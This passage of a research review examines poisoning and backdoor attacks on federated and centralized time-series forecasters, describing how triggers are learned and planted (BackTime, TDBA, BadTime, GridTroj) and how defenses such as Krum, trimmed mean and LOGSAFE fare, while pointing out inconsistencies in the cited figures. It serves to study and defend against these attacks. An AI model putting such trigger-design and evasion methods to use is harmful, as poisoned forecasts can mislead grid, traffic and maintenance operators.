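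Fake traffic injection's success against the median is also hard to explain. False values shift the median according to which side of it they fall on, regardless of how far away they are. Fake traffic injection and MPAF pull in the same direction, so the same share of fakes should shift the median by about the same amount. Yet the error stayed at 0.211 under MPAF and reached the cap under fake traffic injection. With 10% fakes, the median held the error under fake traffic injection to 0.258. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 20% to the model's limited tolerance for malicious stations, but that does not explain why the two attacks had such different effects.

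The study's own defense is global-local inconsistency detection (GLID). For each parameter, the server computes the mean and standard deviation of the values it receives. It discards values more than three standard deviations from the mean and gives the others less weight the farther they lie from it. However, fake values inflate the standard deviation, which can keep them within the cutoff. If 80 stations send 2 and 20 send −38, the mean is −6 and the standard deviation is 16. The fakes are then only two standard deviations from the mean, so the server keeps them. This may explain why GLID left an error of 72.4, more than 300 times the clean level. But the same arithmetic applies to MPAF, and GLID apparently worked perfectly against that attack.

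The mean squared error of any set of forecasts is at least the square of the mean absolute error, but some of the figures Zhang and colleagues report are inconsistent with this. For GLID under fake traffic injection, they report a mean absolute error of 72.4 and a mean squared error of 27.5, when the latter should be above 5,000. Their figures for Zheng and Li's attack under plain averaging (0.698 and 0.294) have the same problem. Either some of these values are wrong or the two measures use different scales.

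A follow-up by the same group adds little independent support. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks*, applied the attack and GLID to virtual copies of base stations and reported the same pattern. But every mean absolute error below the cap in the original table reappears exactly 0.070 higher in the follow-up's first training stage, and separate experiments would be very unlikely to differ by a constant. Other work has firmly established that plain averaging fails against large false updates, but the claim that 20% fakes can destroy a forecaster protected by the median needs replication.

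### False temperatures in nine regions

Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting*, poisoned training targets instead of updates. They divided part of a European weather dataset into a three-by-three grid and treated each region as a client. The data contain a temperature map for every three hours from 2015 to 2020. The model predicted the next map from the current and previous ones. One, three or five of the nine clients were malicious, and each attacker needed only its own data and training code.

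In the first attack, malicious clients subtract 2 kelvins (K) from every target temperature, a steady bias that might pass for a regional difference. In the second, they overwrite a square in the top-left corner of every target map, roughly a tenth of its area, with the highest temperature in the normalized range, about 318 K (45°C). In the results below, the attacks start in the first round. A negative mean bias means the forecasts are too cold.

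| Attack | Malicious clients | Mean bias (K) | Mean absolute error (K) | Mean squared error, plain averaging | Mean squared error, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.04 | 1.51 | 4.12 | 4.39 |
| Steady bias | 1 | −1.88 | 2.18 | 7.74 | 4.68 |
| Steady bias | 3 | −2.08 | 2.33 | 8.60 | 4.30 |
| Steady bias | 5 | −2.09 | 2.32 | 8.25 | 4.35 |
| Hot patch | 1 | +0.39 | 1.56 | 4.27 | 15.81 |
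| Hot patch | 3 | +0.18 | 1.63 | 4.74 | 33.35 |
| Hot patch | 5 | +1.11 | 2.58 | 22.17 | 22.42 |

A single client with the steady bias made forecasts almost as cold as five did. If the shared model learned the average target of nine equal clients, one client's shift of 2 K would lower the forecasts by about 0.22 K, but they fell by 1.88 K. Chichifoi and colleagues argue that the bias builds up because the server aggregates it round after round. However, the eight honest clients train against it in every round, and the attacker does not scale up its update. The patch attack fit expectations better, having little effect until malicious clients were in the majority.

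The study tested only one defense, the trimmed mean. With nine clients and a trim ratio of 0.2, the server drops about one value from each end for every parameter. That is too few to remove three or five attackers, yet, puzzlingly, the trimmed mean kept the error under the steady bias close to its level without an attack. Chichifoi and colleagues explain that the biased updates were outliers, but five of the nine clients cannot all be outliers.

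The trimmed mean made the patch attack more damaging. With three attackers, the mean squared error was 33.35, seven times as high as under plain averaging. Chichifoi and colleagues suggest that the patch produced updates within the normal range for regions with different weather, so the server kept them and discarded honest ones. This could explain why trimming failed to help, but it hardly explains why trimming made an attack that was nearly harmless under plain averaging so destructive.

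The study also gives the length of training as five rounds in one place and ten in another, and one row of results for a delayed bias attack repeats the error figures of a delayed patch attack. The experiment is good evidence that false targets at a few clients can bias a shared forecaster, but much weaker evidence of how large the bias would be or whether trimming would remove it.

### Noise in household energy data

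In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) compared crude noise with noise designed to increase forecast error. They used half-hourly meter readings from 20 Australian households to forecast electricity use, solar generation and net demand (use minus generation). They grouped the households into random pairs and made one household in each pair malicious, choosing this 50% share of attackers as a stress test.

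The malicious household adds noise to the energy readings in its training histories. The crude version of the attack uses random noise. In the designed version, the household trains a small forecaster on its own clean data as a stand-in for the shared model, then trains a second network to generate the noise that most increases the stand-in's error. Earlier researchers used similar generators against image classifiers, but this one maximizes squared forecast error. Both versions keep the noise within the same limits.

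The backdoor version adds noise only between 10:30 and 12:30. The time of day is the trigger, so, as with the green cars that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, the attacker does not need to tamper with later inputs. The attack makes forecasts worse during those two hours but does not force them to a chosen value, so there is no attack success rate to compare with those of image backdoors.

The table shows how much the strongest noise raised the honest households' root mean squared error. The backdoor columns cover only the two target hours.

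| Forecast | Poisoning, random noise | Poisoning, designed noise | Backdoor, random noise | Backdoor, designed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | +20% | +46% | +14% | +9% |
| Solar generation | +41% | +131% | +18% | +48% |
| Net demand | +27% | +27% | +24% | +26% |

Designed noise did much more damage to solar forecasts than random noise, raising the error from 0.068 to 0.157 on normalized data. Sievers and colleagues suggest this is because solar output follows similar patterns across buildings, so noise learned at one household also disrupts forecasts at another. For net demand, designed noise did no more damage than random noise at full strength, but at two-thirds of that strength it raised the error by 49%, compared with 22% for random noise. In the backdoor attack on electricity use, random noise did slightly more damage.

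The backdoor was also less selective for solar forecasts. Outside the target hours, designed noise raised the error by 25% for solar generation, but by 2% for electricity use and 4% for net demand. An operator monitoring overall error would therefore be more likely to notice the attack on solar forecasts.

Sievers and colleagues tried four defenses: enlarging the groups from two households to five, giving less weight to updates with high validation error, letting honest households retrain the shared model on their own data, and combining all three. The next table gives the change in error under the strongest designed noise, relative to the shared model without an attack.

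| Defense against poisoning | Electricity use | Solar generation | Net demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +46% | +131% | +27% |
| Groups of five | +1% | +35% | +9% |
| Weighting by validation error | +4% | +2% | +4% |
| Local retraining | −11% | −2% | −13% |
| All three | −17% | +1% | −18% |

The negative figures for retraining combine any recovery from the attack with the benefit of fitting the model to each household, which would probably reduce its error even without an attack. Sievers and colleagues do not report results for a clean model with retraining, so the results don't show how much damage remained. Because retraining can last for up to 50 passes over the household's data, a fair test would compare the result with a model that the household had trained alone, to see whether federated learning still offered any benefit.

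Larger groups also reduce the number of attackers, from ten with pairs to four with groups of five, because the experiment keeps one attacker per group. An operator facing ten malicious households would not get this reduction by enlarging the groups. Weighting by validation error worked well against designed noise in the poisoning test, but much less well against random noise, where the error remained 17–23% above the clean level. It also did nothing to stop the backdoor in forecasts of electricity use. A model that is wrong for only two hours a day can still score well on validation data that covers the whole day.

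### Steady bias or large errors?

A small, steady bias may matter more or less than a rare, large error, depending on how people use the forecast. None of the three federated studies measured this. Chichifoi and colleagues mention hidden warming trends, frost warnings and energy planning, and Sievers and colleagues mention battery scheduling and grid balancing, but both measured only forecast error.

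In the temperature study, one malicious client raised the mean absolute error by 44% with the steady bias and by 3% with the hot patch. With five malicious clients, the bias raised it by 53% and the patch by 70%. The gap was wider in mean squared error, which gives more weight to the large errors in one corner of the map, and the patch's was 2.7 times the bias's.

Averaging also does not remove a steady bias. The clean model was typically off by about 1.5 K, but its positive and negative errors nearly canceled out, leaving a mean bias of −0.04 K. With one biased client, the mean bias was −1.88 K, so an average of many forecasts used to follow a long-term trend would be almost 2 K too low. A farmer who needs a frost warning for one place might suffer more from the patch than from the steady bias, if the farm lay inside the patch. Absolute and squared errors don't show the direction of an error,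 so an operator looking for a steady bias would have to average the signed errors against trusted measurements.

Jagielski and colleagues came closer to measuring consequences, but they studied centralized linear models and attacks that caused large errors. In a case study on the blood thinner warfarin, their attack changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%, and for a tenth of those patients by 359%. They did not calculate how these changes would affect patients' health.

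## Whether robust aggregation protects federated forecasters

In the traffic and temperature studies, robust aggregation stopped some attacks but not others. Most robust rules rely on honest clients sending similar updates, and honest forecasters' updates may differ too much.

### How differences between honest clients hide an attacker

Suppose five honest clients and two malicious ones each send an update for a single parameter. In both rows below, the honest updates average 1.0 and each attacker sends a value of 3. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values, and Krum assumes two attackers.

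| Honest updates | Malicious updates | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 3, 3 | 1.57 | 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.0 |
| −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 1.57 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

All three robust rules give a result close to 1.0 when the honest clients nearly agree, but they do worse than the plain average when those clients disagree. Krum does worst because the two malicious updates are identical to the honest update of 3, so each of the three scores 1, while the honest update of 1 scores 6. The server therefore adopts the value the attackers wanted, even though in theory Krum can tolerate two attackers among seven clients.

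A server that receives only these updates cannot distinguish the honest client that sent 3 from the attackers. Clipping updates to a length of 1.1 leaves the first group's honest updates unchanged but shrinks two honest updates in the second group. An update's distance from the others helps identify attackers only when honest updates are similar.

Nguyen, An and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Logic-guided Robust Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks*, argue that honest image classifiers usually converge because they share features and a goal, whereas a time series often follows patterns specific to one client. A commuter road, for example, has two peaks every weekday, while a road to the coast may be busiest on Saturdays. Honest forecasting models then diverge, especially in early rounds, and a poisoned model can end up close to some of them. The same differences would weaken FLAME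 and FLDetector, which group clients, and robust learning rate, which needs honest clients' updates to agree in sign.

The arithmetic is correct, but it also applies to image classifiers. Khan and colleagues found that skewed labels alone made an attack on the trimmed mean much more damaging on Fashion-MNIST. Forecasters would be harder to protect only if differences between series made honest updates vary more than skewed labels do, and Nguyen and colleagues did not compare the two. A direct test would make the clients' series gradually less alike while keeping the task and the attack the same.

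### Checking forecasts with temporal logic

Nguyen and colleagues' own defense, LOGSAFE (first posted as FLORAL), compares clients' forecasts instead of their updates. In each round, the server runs every client's model on the same clean data and checks whether each model's forecasts stay within limits that most groups of clients meet.

The server states these limits in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a quantity behaves over time. For example, the formula

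$$\square_{[7,9]}\,(200 \le x \le 900)$$

means that $x$, say the number of vehicles per hour on a road, stays between 200 and 900 at every moment from 7 to 9 o'clock. The square stands for "always". With a diamond, for "eventually", the formula would require $x$ to be in that range at least once during those hours. A third operator, "until", requires one condition to hold until another becomes true.

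The server does not have the right limits in advance, so it infers them from the forecasts. It starts from a template with blanks in place of 200 and 900, and a program called TeLEx fills in the tightest limits that all of a client's forecasts satisfy. If a client's forecasts for those hours range from 240 to 860, its limits are 240 and 860.

Nguyen and colleagues list eight kinds of property that a server could mine, including rules that one event must follow another. Their experiments use only the simplest, an upper and a lower limit for each future time step. These limits are tight, so they are roughly the highest and lowest values the model predicts for that step. The experiments therefore test a range check and leave open whether more complex logic would help.

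Next, the server groups clients with similar limits using FINCH, a clustering method that does not require the number of groups to be set in advance. It averages the limits within each cluster and takes the median across clusters as the shared limit. Suppose three clients have upper limits near 900, two have limits near 1,200, and five attackers have limits near 3,000. The median across the three clusters is 1,200, whereas the median across the ten clients would be 2,100. A large group of attackers counts no more than a small group of honest clients. But if the attackers split into two clusters, at 2,800 and 3,200, the median across clusters rises to 2,000.

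The server then scores each client by the share of its forecast values that lie within the shared limits, and averages this score over all rounds in which the client has taken part. After normalizing the scores, it keeps client $i$ only if

$$\theta_i \ge \gamma \max_j \theta_j$$

where $\theta_i$ is the client's score and $\gamma$ is a cutoff. Nguyen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 on one dataset and 0.2 on the other, so on the second a client stays in as long as it has a fifth of the best score. They recommend a value between the estimated share of malicious clients and 0.5. The operator therefore needs a rough idea of how many attackers there are, as with Krum.

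LOGSAFE also needs clean data at the server. Nguyen and colleagues describe these data as limited and unlabeled, but in forecasting the labels are later values of the same series. A server with long enough clean series could measure each client's forecast error directly, much as Sievers and colleagues weighted households' updates by validation error. Nguyen and colleagues compared LOGSAFE only with rules that use no clean data, and did not test such a defense or FLTrust, which also uses clean server data.

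*Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, 2023) and *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) also use time-series methods to find attackers. The series they analyze are the parameters of clients' image classifiers, so their results are not evidence about forecasting.

### Errors on mobile and road traffic

Nguyen and colleagues tested LOGSAFE on two datasets. PDCCH contains measurements from three mobile base stations in Barcelona, which they split among 30 clients. The model predicts five measurements for the next time step from the previous ten steps. FHWA contains hourly road traffic from 15 US states, split among 100 clients, and the model predicts the next 24 hours from the previous five days. In the main tests, the clients spend 20 rounds training a simple recurrent neural network, which reads a series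 one step at a time. Half the clients take part in each round unless otherwise stated.

In the untargeted attack, malicious clients send random updates. In the targeted attack, they move selected training targets to the opposite end of the feasible range. On a scale from 0 to 100, for example, a target of 20 might become 100. They combine these false targets with projected gradient descent, constrain-and-scale, or model replacement.

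The table gives mean squared errors. The share of malicious clients appears to be 20% except in the last column. ARAGG is an aggregation rule that averages clients' updates in small groups and smooths them over time before combining them.

| Aggregation rule | PDCCH, random updates, all clients take part | FHWA, random updates | FHWA, false targets | FHWA, false targets with constrain-and-scale | FHWA, random updates, 50% malicious |
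|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.0066 | 0.0107 | 0.0257 | 0.0049 | 0.0065 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.8706 | 6.326 | 0.0279 | 1.001 | 18.05 |
| RFA (geometric median) | 0.0053 | 0.0052 | 0.0126 | 0.0135 | 0.0069 |
| ARAGG | 0.0056 | 0.0487 | 0.2211 | 0.5772 | 0.8945 |
| FoolsGold | 0.0591 | 0.4878 | 0.1333 | 2.394 | 0.9113 |
| FLAME | 0.0047 | 0.0133 | 0.0297 | 0.0358 | 5.844 |
| Robust learning rate | 33.21 | 1.488 | 0.0254 | 1.325 | 3.689 |
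| FLDetector | 0.0168 | 0.0295 | 0.0233 | 0.0194 | 9.460 |
| LOGSAFE | 0.0045 | 0.0021 → 0.0011 | 0.0014 | 0.0012 | 0.0019 |

Where the LOGSAFE row gives two figures, the first is from a test with all FHWA clients and the second is from the usual test with half of them. In the test with all clients, RFA's error was 0.0027, and its mean absolute error was slightly lower than LOGSAFE's.

Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and robust learning rate often fail badly. With random updates on FHWA, Multi-Krum's error is more than 1,000 times RFA's. RFA's error never exceeds 0.0135 on either dataset, and Krum's never exceeds 0.0268. Both RFA and Krum measure distances between updates, so their low errors are some evidence against the claim that distances stop being useful when forecasting clients differ. Random updates are far from one another as well as from the honest ones, which helps explain why both methods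 work even when half the clients send them. Attackers who all sent the same false update would be a harder test.

Some of the failures probably come from the settings. For robust learning rate, Nguyen and colleagues used a threshold of 1, reasoning that each round contains at most one attacker. But with 50 clients per round, 20% of them malicious, their own formula gives a threshold between 11 and 40. With a threshold of 1, the server reverses a step only when positive and negative signs are exactly tied, so the rule is almost identical to plain averaging. Multi-Krum ranks updates by the same scores as Krum, so its much larger errors suggest that the server kept too many updates.

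The results also contain inconsistencies. On PDCCH, with half of the clients taking part, six of the eight standard defenses have exactly the same errors under random updates as under false targets. A defense that rejected every attacker could produce such a match. RFA's errors also match, even though it uses every update and so could not easily produce one. Multi-Krum's error under random updates in this setting is 0.0105 in one set of results and 0.7665 in another. Nguyen and colleagues may have entered the false-target results in the wrong column.

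Most defenses also have identical errors whether or not the attacker uses projected gradient descent. This may be harmless, since the projection changes nothing if the attacker's model stays within the permitted distance, but in that case the two attacks amount to one experiment. LOGSAFE's own figures on FHWA are the same for three of the four targeted attacks.

The reported errors do not support the headline claim that LOGSAFE cut the error by 93.27% compared with the second-best defense. Under targeted attacks, the largest reduction is 89.6%, on FHWA with projected gradient descent, where RFA's error is 0.0135 and LOGSAFE's is 0.0014. On PDCCH, the reduction is at most about 21%. The larger gain on FHWA fits the argument about differences between clients, since FHWA's series come from 15 states and PDCCH's come from three base stations. But the two datasets also differ in task, forecast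 length and number of clients.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested attackers who know how LOGSAFE works. These attackers infer the expected limits from the shared model and train their own models to stay within them. The study gives no loss function or procedure for enforcing the limits, so the strength of the attack is hard to judge. With 30% malicious clients, the error rose from 0.0011 to 0.0023, and with 50%, from 0.0019 to 0.0026. The lower figures match those for random updates on FHWA, so they do not show how much error false targets would have caused without the adaptation.

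Nguyen and colleagues attribute the small effect to a trade-off, in which a malicious model that stays within the limits has to behave much like an honest one. The narrower the limits, the more this constrains the attacker. With limits of 200 and 900 vehicles and a true value of 300, a forecast of 850 is badly wrong but still allowed. A steady bias like the 2 K shift in the temperature study would also leave most forecasts inside the limits. The main tests use targets at the extremes of the range, which a range check should catch most easily.

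### Honest and hostile differences between aircraft operators

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, studied both attacks on a federation and differences among its honest clients. They used C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated jet engines run to failure. The model takes readings from 17 sensors over 30 flight cycles, estimates how many cycles the engine has left (capped at 125), and classifies whether it is within 30 cycles of failure. This is close to forecasting, although the model does not predict future sensor values.

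In an experiment by Mitra and colleagues, four clients held 50 engines each. Two had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types. They report that plain averaging brought no benefit. Its root mean squared error was 17.95 cycles, compared with an average of 17.92 for clients that trained alone and 13.77 for a model trained on all the data together. But the 17.95 comes from a single run. Over the five runs in their attack experiments, plain averaging without an attack had an error of 16.59, which is about a third of the way from the error of training alone to that of training on all the data.

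They got better results with FedRep, a method in which clients share most of the network but keep their own output layers. The error fell to 15.02, which by their count closed 70% of the gap. The comparison makes FedRep look somewhat better than it is, because they tested each client on its own type of engine, while the other figures come from a combined test set.

Honest clients can send broadly similar updates even when their series differ. Mitra and colleagues also tried a version that groups clients when the updates to their shared layers have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. In all three runs, the best model came from a round in which all four clients were in one group, so their updates to these layers pointed in broadly similar directions even though the clients had different faults. The experiment had only four clients, and the comparison left out the output layers, where most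 of the differences may lie.

One of the four clients attacks by flipping its near-failure labels, multiplying its update by −10 or −2, or planting a backdoor. In another attack, two clients multiply their updates by −10. The table gives root mean squared errors in cycles, averaged over five runs, except in the last row.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Median or trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
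| None | 16.59 | 16.72 | 18.65 |
| Flipped labels | 28.70 | 21.71 | 23.81 |
| One update × −2 | 73.60 | 25.26 | 23.81 |
| One update × −10 | 84.03 | 25.76 | 23.81 |
| Two updates × −10 | 84.03 | 84.03 | 23.97 |
| Backdoor | 16.86 | 17.35 | 19.61 |
| Backdoor, attack success rate | 94.9% | 49.8% | 6.4% |

The median and the trimmed mean share a column because, with four clients, both average the two middle values. Krum is the only rule that withstands two attackers. Without an attack, however, clients would do better on this measure by training alone, which gives an average error of 17.92, compared with 18.65 under Krum.

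Krum's error is exactly the same under three attacks. Mitra and colleagues explain that, in each run, the server selects the same honest client whichever attack the malicious client uses. The error was about 19 in four of the five runs and about 41 in the fifth. With four clients and one assumed attacker, Krum scores each update by the distance to its single nearest neighbor, so the two closest clients tie for the lowest score. Two of the clients have two types of fault, and one of them is the attacker. The other then has no honest counterpart, so the server may rarely select its update. In that case, Krum would exclude both the attacker and an honest client whose update is different.

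Krum's success against two attackers also depends on their sending different updates. Each multiplies its own honest update by −10, which puts the two malicious updates ten times as far apart as the honest ones would have been. If both had sent the same update, the distance would have been zero, and Krum would have selected it. Dao and colleagues saw Krum fail in this way against scaled image backdoors. Four clients are also too few for Krum's formal guarantee, as Mitra and colleagues acknowledge.

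The backdoor makes an engine that is about to fail look healthy. The attacker takes 30% of its training examples, sets the last reading of a compressor temperature sensor to 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, and relabels the engine as healthy. Under plain averaging, the trigger hid 94.9% of imminent failures, while the error on clean data stayed within its normal variation.

Keeping separate output layers did not protect the honest clients, because the poisoned layers were the shared ones. With FedRep alone, the backdoor succeeded on their models 63% of the time, ranging from 14% to 100% across runs. When the server applied Krum to the shared layers, the rate fell to 2.8%, but forecast error rose from 15.79 to 17.63, which lost much of FedRep's benefit.

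Mitra and colleagues repeated the experiments with six clients. A single attacker now had less influence, and the backdoor's success rate under plain averaging fell to 45.8%. It was 11.6% under the median and 3.4% under Krum. When two of the six clients multiplied their updates by −10, the trimmed mean failed completely because it removed only one value from each end. The median's error rose from 16.4 to 37.3. Two attackers among six clients can't push the median of a parameter outside the range of honest values, but they can push it toward one end of that range, as in the second row of the opening example, and here that was enough to more than double the error.

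A harder test used four clients with engines that operate under six flight conditions. The backdoor succeeded 92.6% of the time under the median and 16.1% under Krum. Against flipped labels, Krum's error was 31.5, worse than the 28.1 under plain averaging.

All of these backdoor results come from tests with a fixed trigger and an attacker who does not try to evade Krum. Mitra and colleagues point to an attack that poisons only a few layers of a network and has bypassed Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLAME, with success rates of up to 97%. They expect that Krum would probably not stop it in their setting either.

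## Backdoor triggers in time-series models

In the engine study, a single false sensor reading made the model label a failing engine as healthy. A backdoor in a forecaster has to do more than change one label, because it must make the model predict a whole series of future values that the attacker chose in advance. Researchers have published several such attacks since 2024, and two defenses designed for forecasters followed in 2026. These studies used models trained on pooled data, so applying their results to federated learning is an inference.

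### How a trigger in a series differs from one in an image

An attacker can see a whole photograph before adding a trigger to it, but a forecasting model reads measurements as they arrive. To distort a forecast made at noon, the attacker must falsify readings before noon, without knowing what the true ones will be. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes each trigger only from the values that precede it.

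The trigger occupies certain time steps in certain channels. A channel is one of the series in the model's input, such as the counts from one road sensor. In the training data, the attacker must also write the desired forecast into the series, because training uses the later values as the correct answers. Suppose a sensor has just counted 50 vehicles. The attacker might overwrite the next four counts with 52, 49, 51 and 48 (the trigger) and the seven after that with 55, 60, 65, 70, 65, 60 and 55 (the target pattern). A model trained on many such passages learns to forecast a rise and fall whenever the trigger appears in its input.

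Because training windows overlap, many contain only part of the trigger or the target. Lin and colleagues treat a window as poisoned only if its history includes the whole trigger, and they give more weight to poisoned windows whose future includes more of the target.

Attacks on classifiers of whole series resemble attacks on image classifiers more than forecasting attacks do. The attacker alters a complete recording and changes its single label, and does not need to write the trigger ahead of time or insert a future pattern. In both classification and forecasting, people can rarely spot a false stretch of a series by eye, so researchers judge stealth with anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data looks like and flag departures from it.

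### Learning the trigger

BackTime, the attack of Lin and colleagues, learns its triggers by solving two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_g \; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*(g)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(g) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{forecast}}(\theta; g)$$

In the inner problem, the victim model trains as usual on data containing the trigger $g$, which produces the parameters $\theta^*$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $g$ so that the trained model's forecasts match the target pattern. Solving this exactly would require retraining the victim model for every candidate trigger, so the attacker instead trains a stand-in forecaster and alternates between updating it and updating the network that generates triggers.

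That network links channels whose slow movements are similar, since a trigger that works on one road sensor will probably work on a related one. It limits the trigger's size and pushes its values to sum to roughly zero, so that the trigger looks like ordinary noise. The attacker places triggers at the times when a clean model forecasts worst. Lin and colleagues found in a preliminary test with a fixed trigger that these times were the easiest to poison.

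By default, the attacker poisons 3% of time steps and 30% of channels. The 3% includes only the points where the attacker inserts a trigger and target, and each insertion rewrites 11 values. Up to a third of the values in the attacked channels could therefore be altered, or about 10% of the whole dataset, although overlapping insertions reduce this. Each insertion overlaps 34 training windows when the model predicts 12 steps from the previous 12. If insertions were evenly spaced, they would be about 33 steps apart, and practically every window would contain part of one.

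The table gives mean absolute errors on PEMS03, a dataset of traffic counts from 358 sensors. The last three columns measure the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target, so a low figure means a successful attack. The model without a backdoor received no trigger.

| Model | Clean error, no backdoor | Clean error, BackTime | Distance from target, no backdoor | Distance, random trigger | Distance, BackTime |
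|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 20.00 | 21.23 | 28.63 | 29.30 | 20.83 |
| FEDformer | 15.78 | 16.34 | 39.86 | 15.70 | 14.05 |
| Autoformer | 16.03 | 17.12 | 38.38 | 20.98 | 17.68 |

With BackTime, triggered forecasts are about as close to the attacker's target as ordinary forecasts are to the truth. Error on clean inputs rises by 4–7%, which an operator might not notice. The attacker trains against a FEDformer as a stand-in forecaster, and the attack also transfers to other models.

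The benefit of learning the trigger depends on the forecasting model. A fixed random trigger does almost as well as a learned one on FEDformer, but on TimesNet only the learned trigger changes the forecast.

### Delayed effects and longer forecasts

In BackTime, the target begins immediately after the trigger and at the same moment in every attacked channel. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, argue that an attacker may want a delay. To worsen a traffic jam, for instance, an attacker might want false congestion on detour roads half an hour after the trigger and on the main highway an hour after it.

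The TDBA attack gives each channel its own delay. The trigger generator receives a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the intended starting point, so it can produce different triggers for different delays. Its training loss treats the attacked part of the forecast separately from the rest, which should remain accurate. The experiments again poison 3% of time steps and 30% of channels. With a 12-step forecast and a seven-step target, the delay can be at most five steps, so the experiments cover only a short range of delays.

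On PEMS03, triggered forecasts missed the target by an average of 17.2 with the better version of TDBA and 22.0 with BackTime. Errors on clean inputs were 18.3 for TDBA and 17.5 for BackTime. The gap between the attacks was wider on a weather dataset, where triggered forecasts missed the target by 3.7 with TDBA and 23.2 with BackTime. This comparison puts BackTime at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues trained it with one fixed delay at a time and tested it on delays that varied at random between channels. On the weather data, BackTime did worse than a random trigger, which missed the target by 13.4.

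A later test by Obioma and colleagues raises a more basic doubt about TDBA, because its trigger had, on average, no more effect on poisoned models than on clean ones. They counted an attack as successful when the forecast was closer to the attacker's target than to the true continuation, and measured how much adding the trigger raised the rate of such forecasts in the same model. TDBA's trigger raised it by 19 percentage points in poisoned models and 21 in models trained on clean data. The optimized image triggers in *BackFed* similarly fooled clean models. BackTime's trigger raised the rate by 64 points in poisoned models and 12 in clean ones, so most of its effect does come from poisoning.

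Long forecasts pose a different problem, because a few false readings have to influence predictions hundreds of steps ahead. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a stronger attacker, who trains the model for a customer that has outsourced the training. By default, the attacker poisons 10% of the training windows. The trigger occupies 14 steps in each of two channels, and the target occupies the first 55% of the forecast in one channel.

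The attacker picks trigger channels that strongly influence the target channel and places each piece of the trigger at the time lag where the two channels are most correlated. To build the trigger, the attacker starts from real stretches of data that preceded something resembling the target pattern. The attacker poisons some windows whose true future already resembles that pattern, so that the link between trigger and target is easy to learn, and others whose future looks nothing like it, so that the model has to rely on the trigger. The attacker also gives the backdoor its own weight in the training loss, because ordinary averaging would give so few poisoned values too little influence.

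The results below are mean absolute errors for TimesNet on ETTh1, a dataset of electricity-transformer measurements.

| Steps forecast | Clean error, no backdoor | Clean error, BadTime | Distance from target, no backdoor | Distance, BackTime | Distance, BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 | 0.464 | 0.459 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
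| 720 | 0.493 | 0.508 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

BackTime barely moves long forecasts, whereas BadTime roughly halves their distance from the attacker's target, even at 720 steps. This distance includes the last 45% of the forecast, where the attacker wants the forecast to match the true values, so even a perfect backdoor would leave some error. BadTime may do better partly because its attacker controls training, which BackTime doesn't require. A malicious client in federated learning also controls its own training, but not that of other clients.

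### Targets chosen for the damage they do

A forecast can match the attacker's pattern without being harmful. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked the solar and wind forecasts that an optimizer uses to plan the next day's operation of a local electricity network. They ran each plan under the true conditions and measured the result, which the federated forecasting studies did not do.

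GridTroj, an attack by Chen and colleagues, first finds the part of the day when a forecast error is most costly. It then searches past data for the stretches that would cause the most damage at that time and modifies them within physical limits so that, for example, solar panels do not produce power at night. It chooses which channels to poison in the same way, and works best when it poisons three of the seven. Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the training windows they poisoned.

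The most complex task combined voltage control, battery storage and electric-car charging. With a clean model, the plan cost on average 3% more than one made with perfect knowledge. Under attack, the gap was 17% with BackTime, 20% with BadTime and 28% with GridTroj. Voltage left its permitted range 0.48% of the time under GridTroj, compared with 0.14% with a clean model. The choice of target explains most of GridTroj's lead, since its cost gap fell to 18% when Chen and colleagues replaced its damage-based planning with BackTime's simpler approach.

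In one case, the triggered model predicted too much solar power, so the batteries did not charge enough in advance. The network had to buy electricity at peak prices and cut back car charging in the evening. When Chen and colleagues assumed that the operator could not cut back charging at short notice, the optimizer found no workable plan.

Errors on clean inputs revealed little about the backdoor. On the 33-node test network, GridTroj's mean absolute error was 0.172, compared with 0.163 for a clean model. Triggered forecasts matched the target with a mean squared error of 0.043. However, Chen and colleagues describe their attacker as knowing nothing about the model's design or training, while their procedure trains the forecaster and the trigger generator in turn. The results therefore apply more to an attacker who supplies the model than to one who can only tamper with data.

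### Why defenses from classification fall short

In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen and colleagues found another reason, besides misleading training losses, that defenses borrowed from classifiers failed. Most defenses judge each training window as a unit, but a forecasting attack usually poisons only some of the channels. When 70% of the channels in a window are clean, the whole window looks normal.

In the BackTime attack on PEMS03, triggered forecasts differed from the attacker's target by 14.2 on average across three models. Filtering out suspicious windows increased this difference to 15.2 at best. Methods that try to detect triggered inputs at forecast time did little better than guessing, and some made forecasting many times slower.

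Repairing the trained model helped somewhat. Fine-tuning it on clean data increased the distance to 18.2, and fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs before fine-tuning, increased it to 19.7. Both methods require data that the defender knows to be clean.

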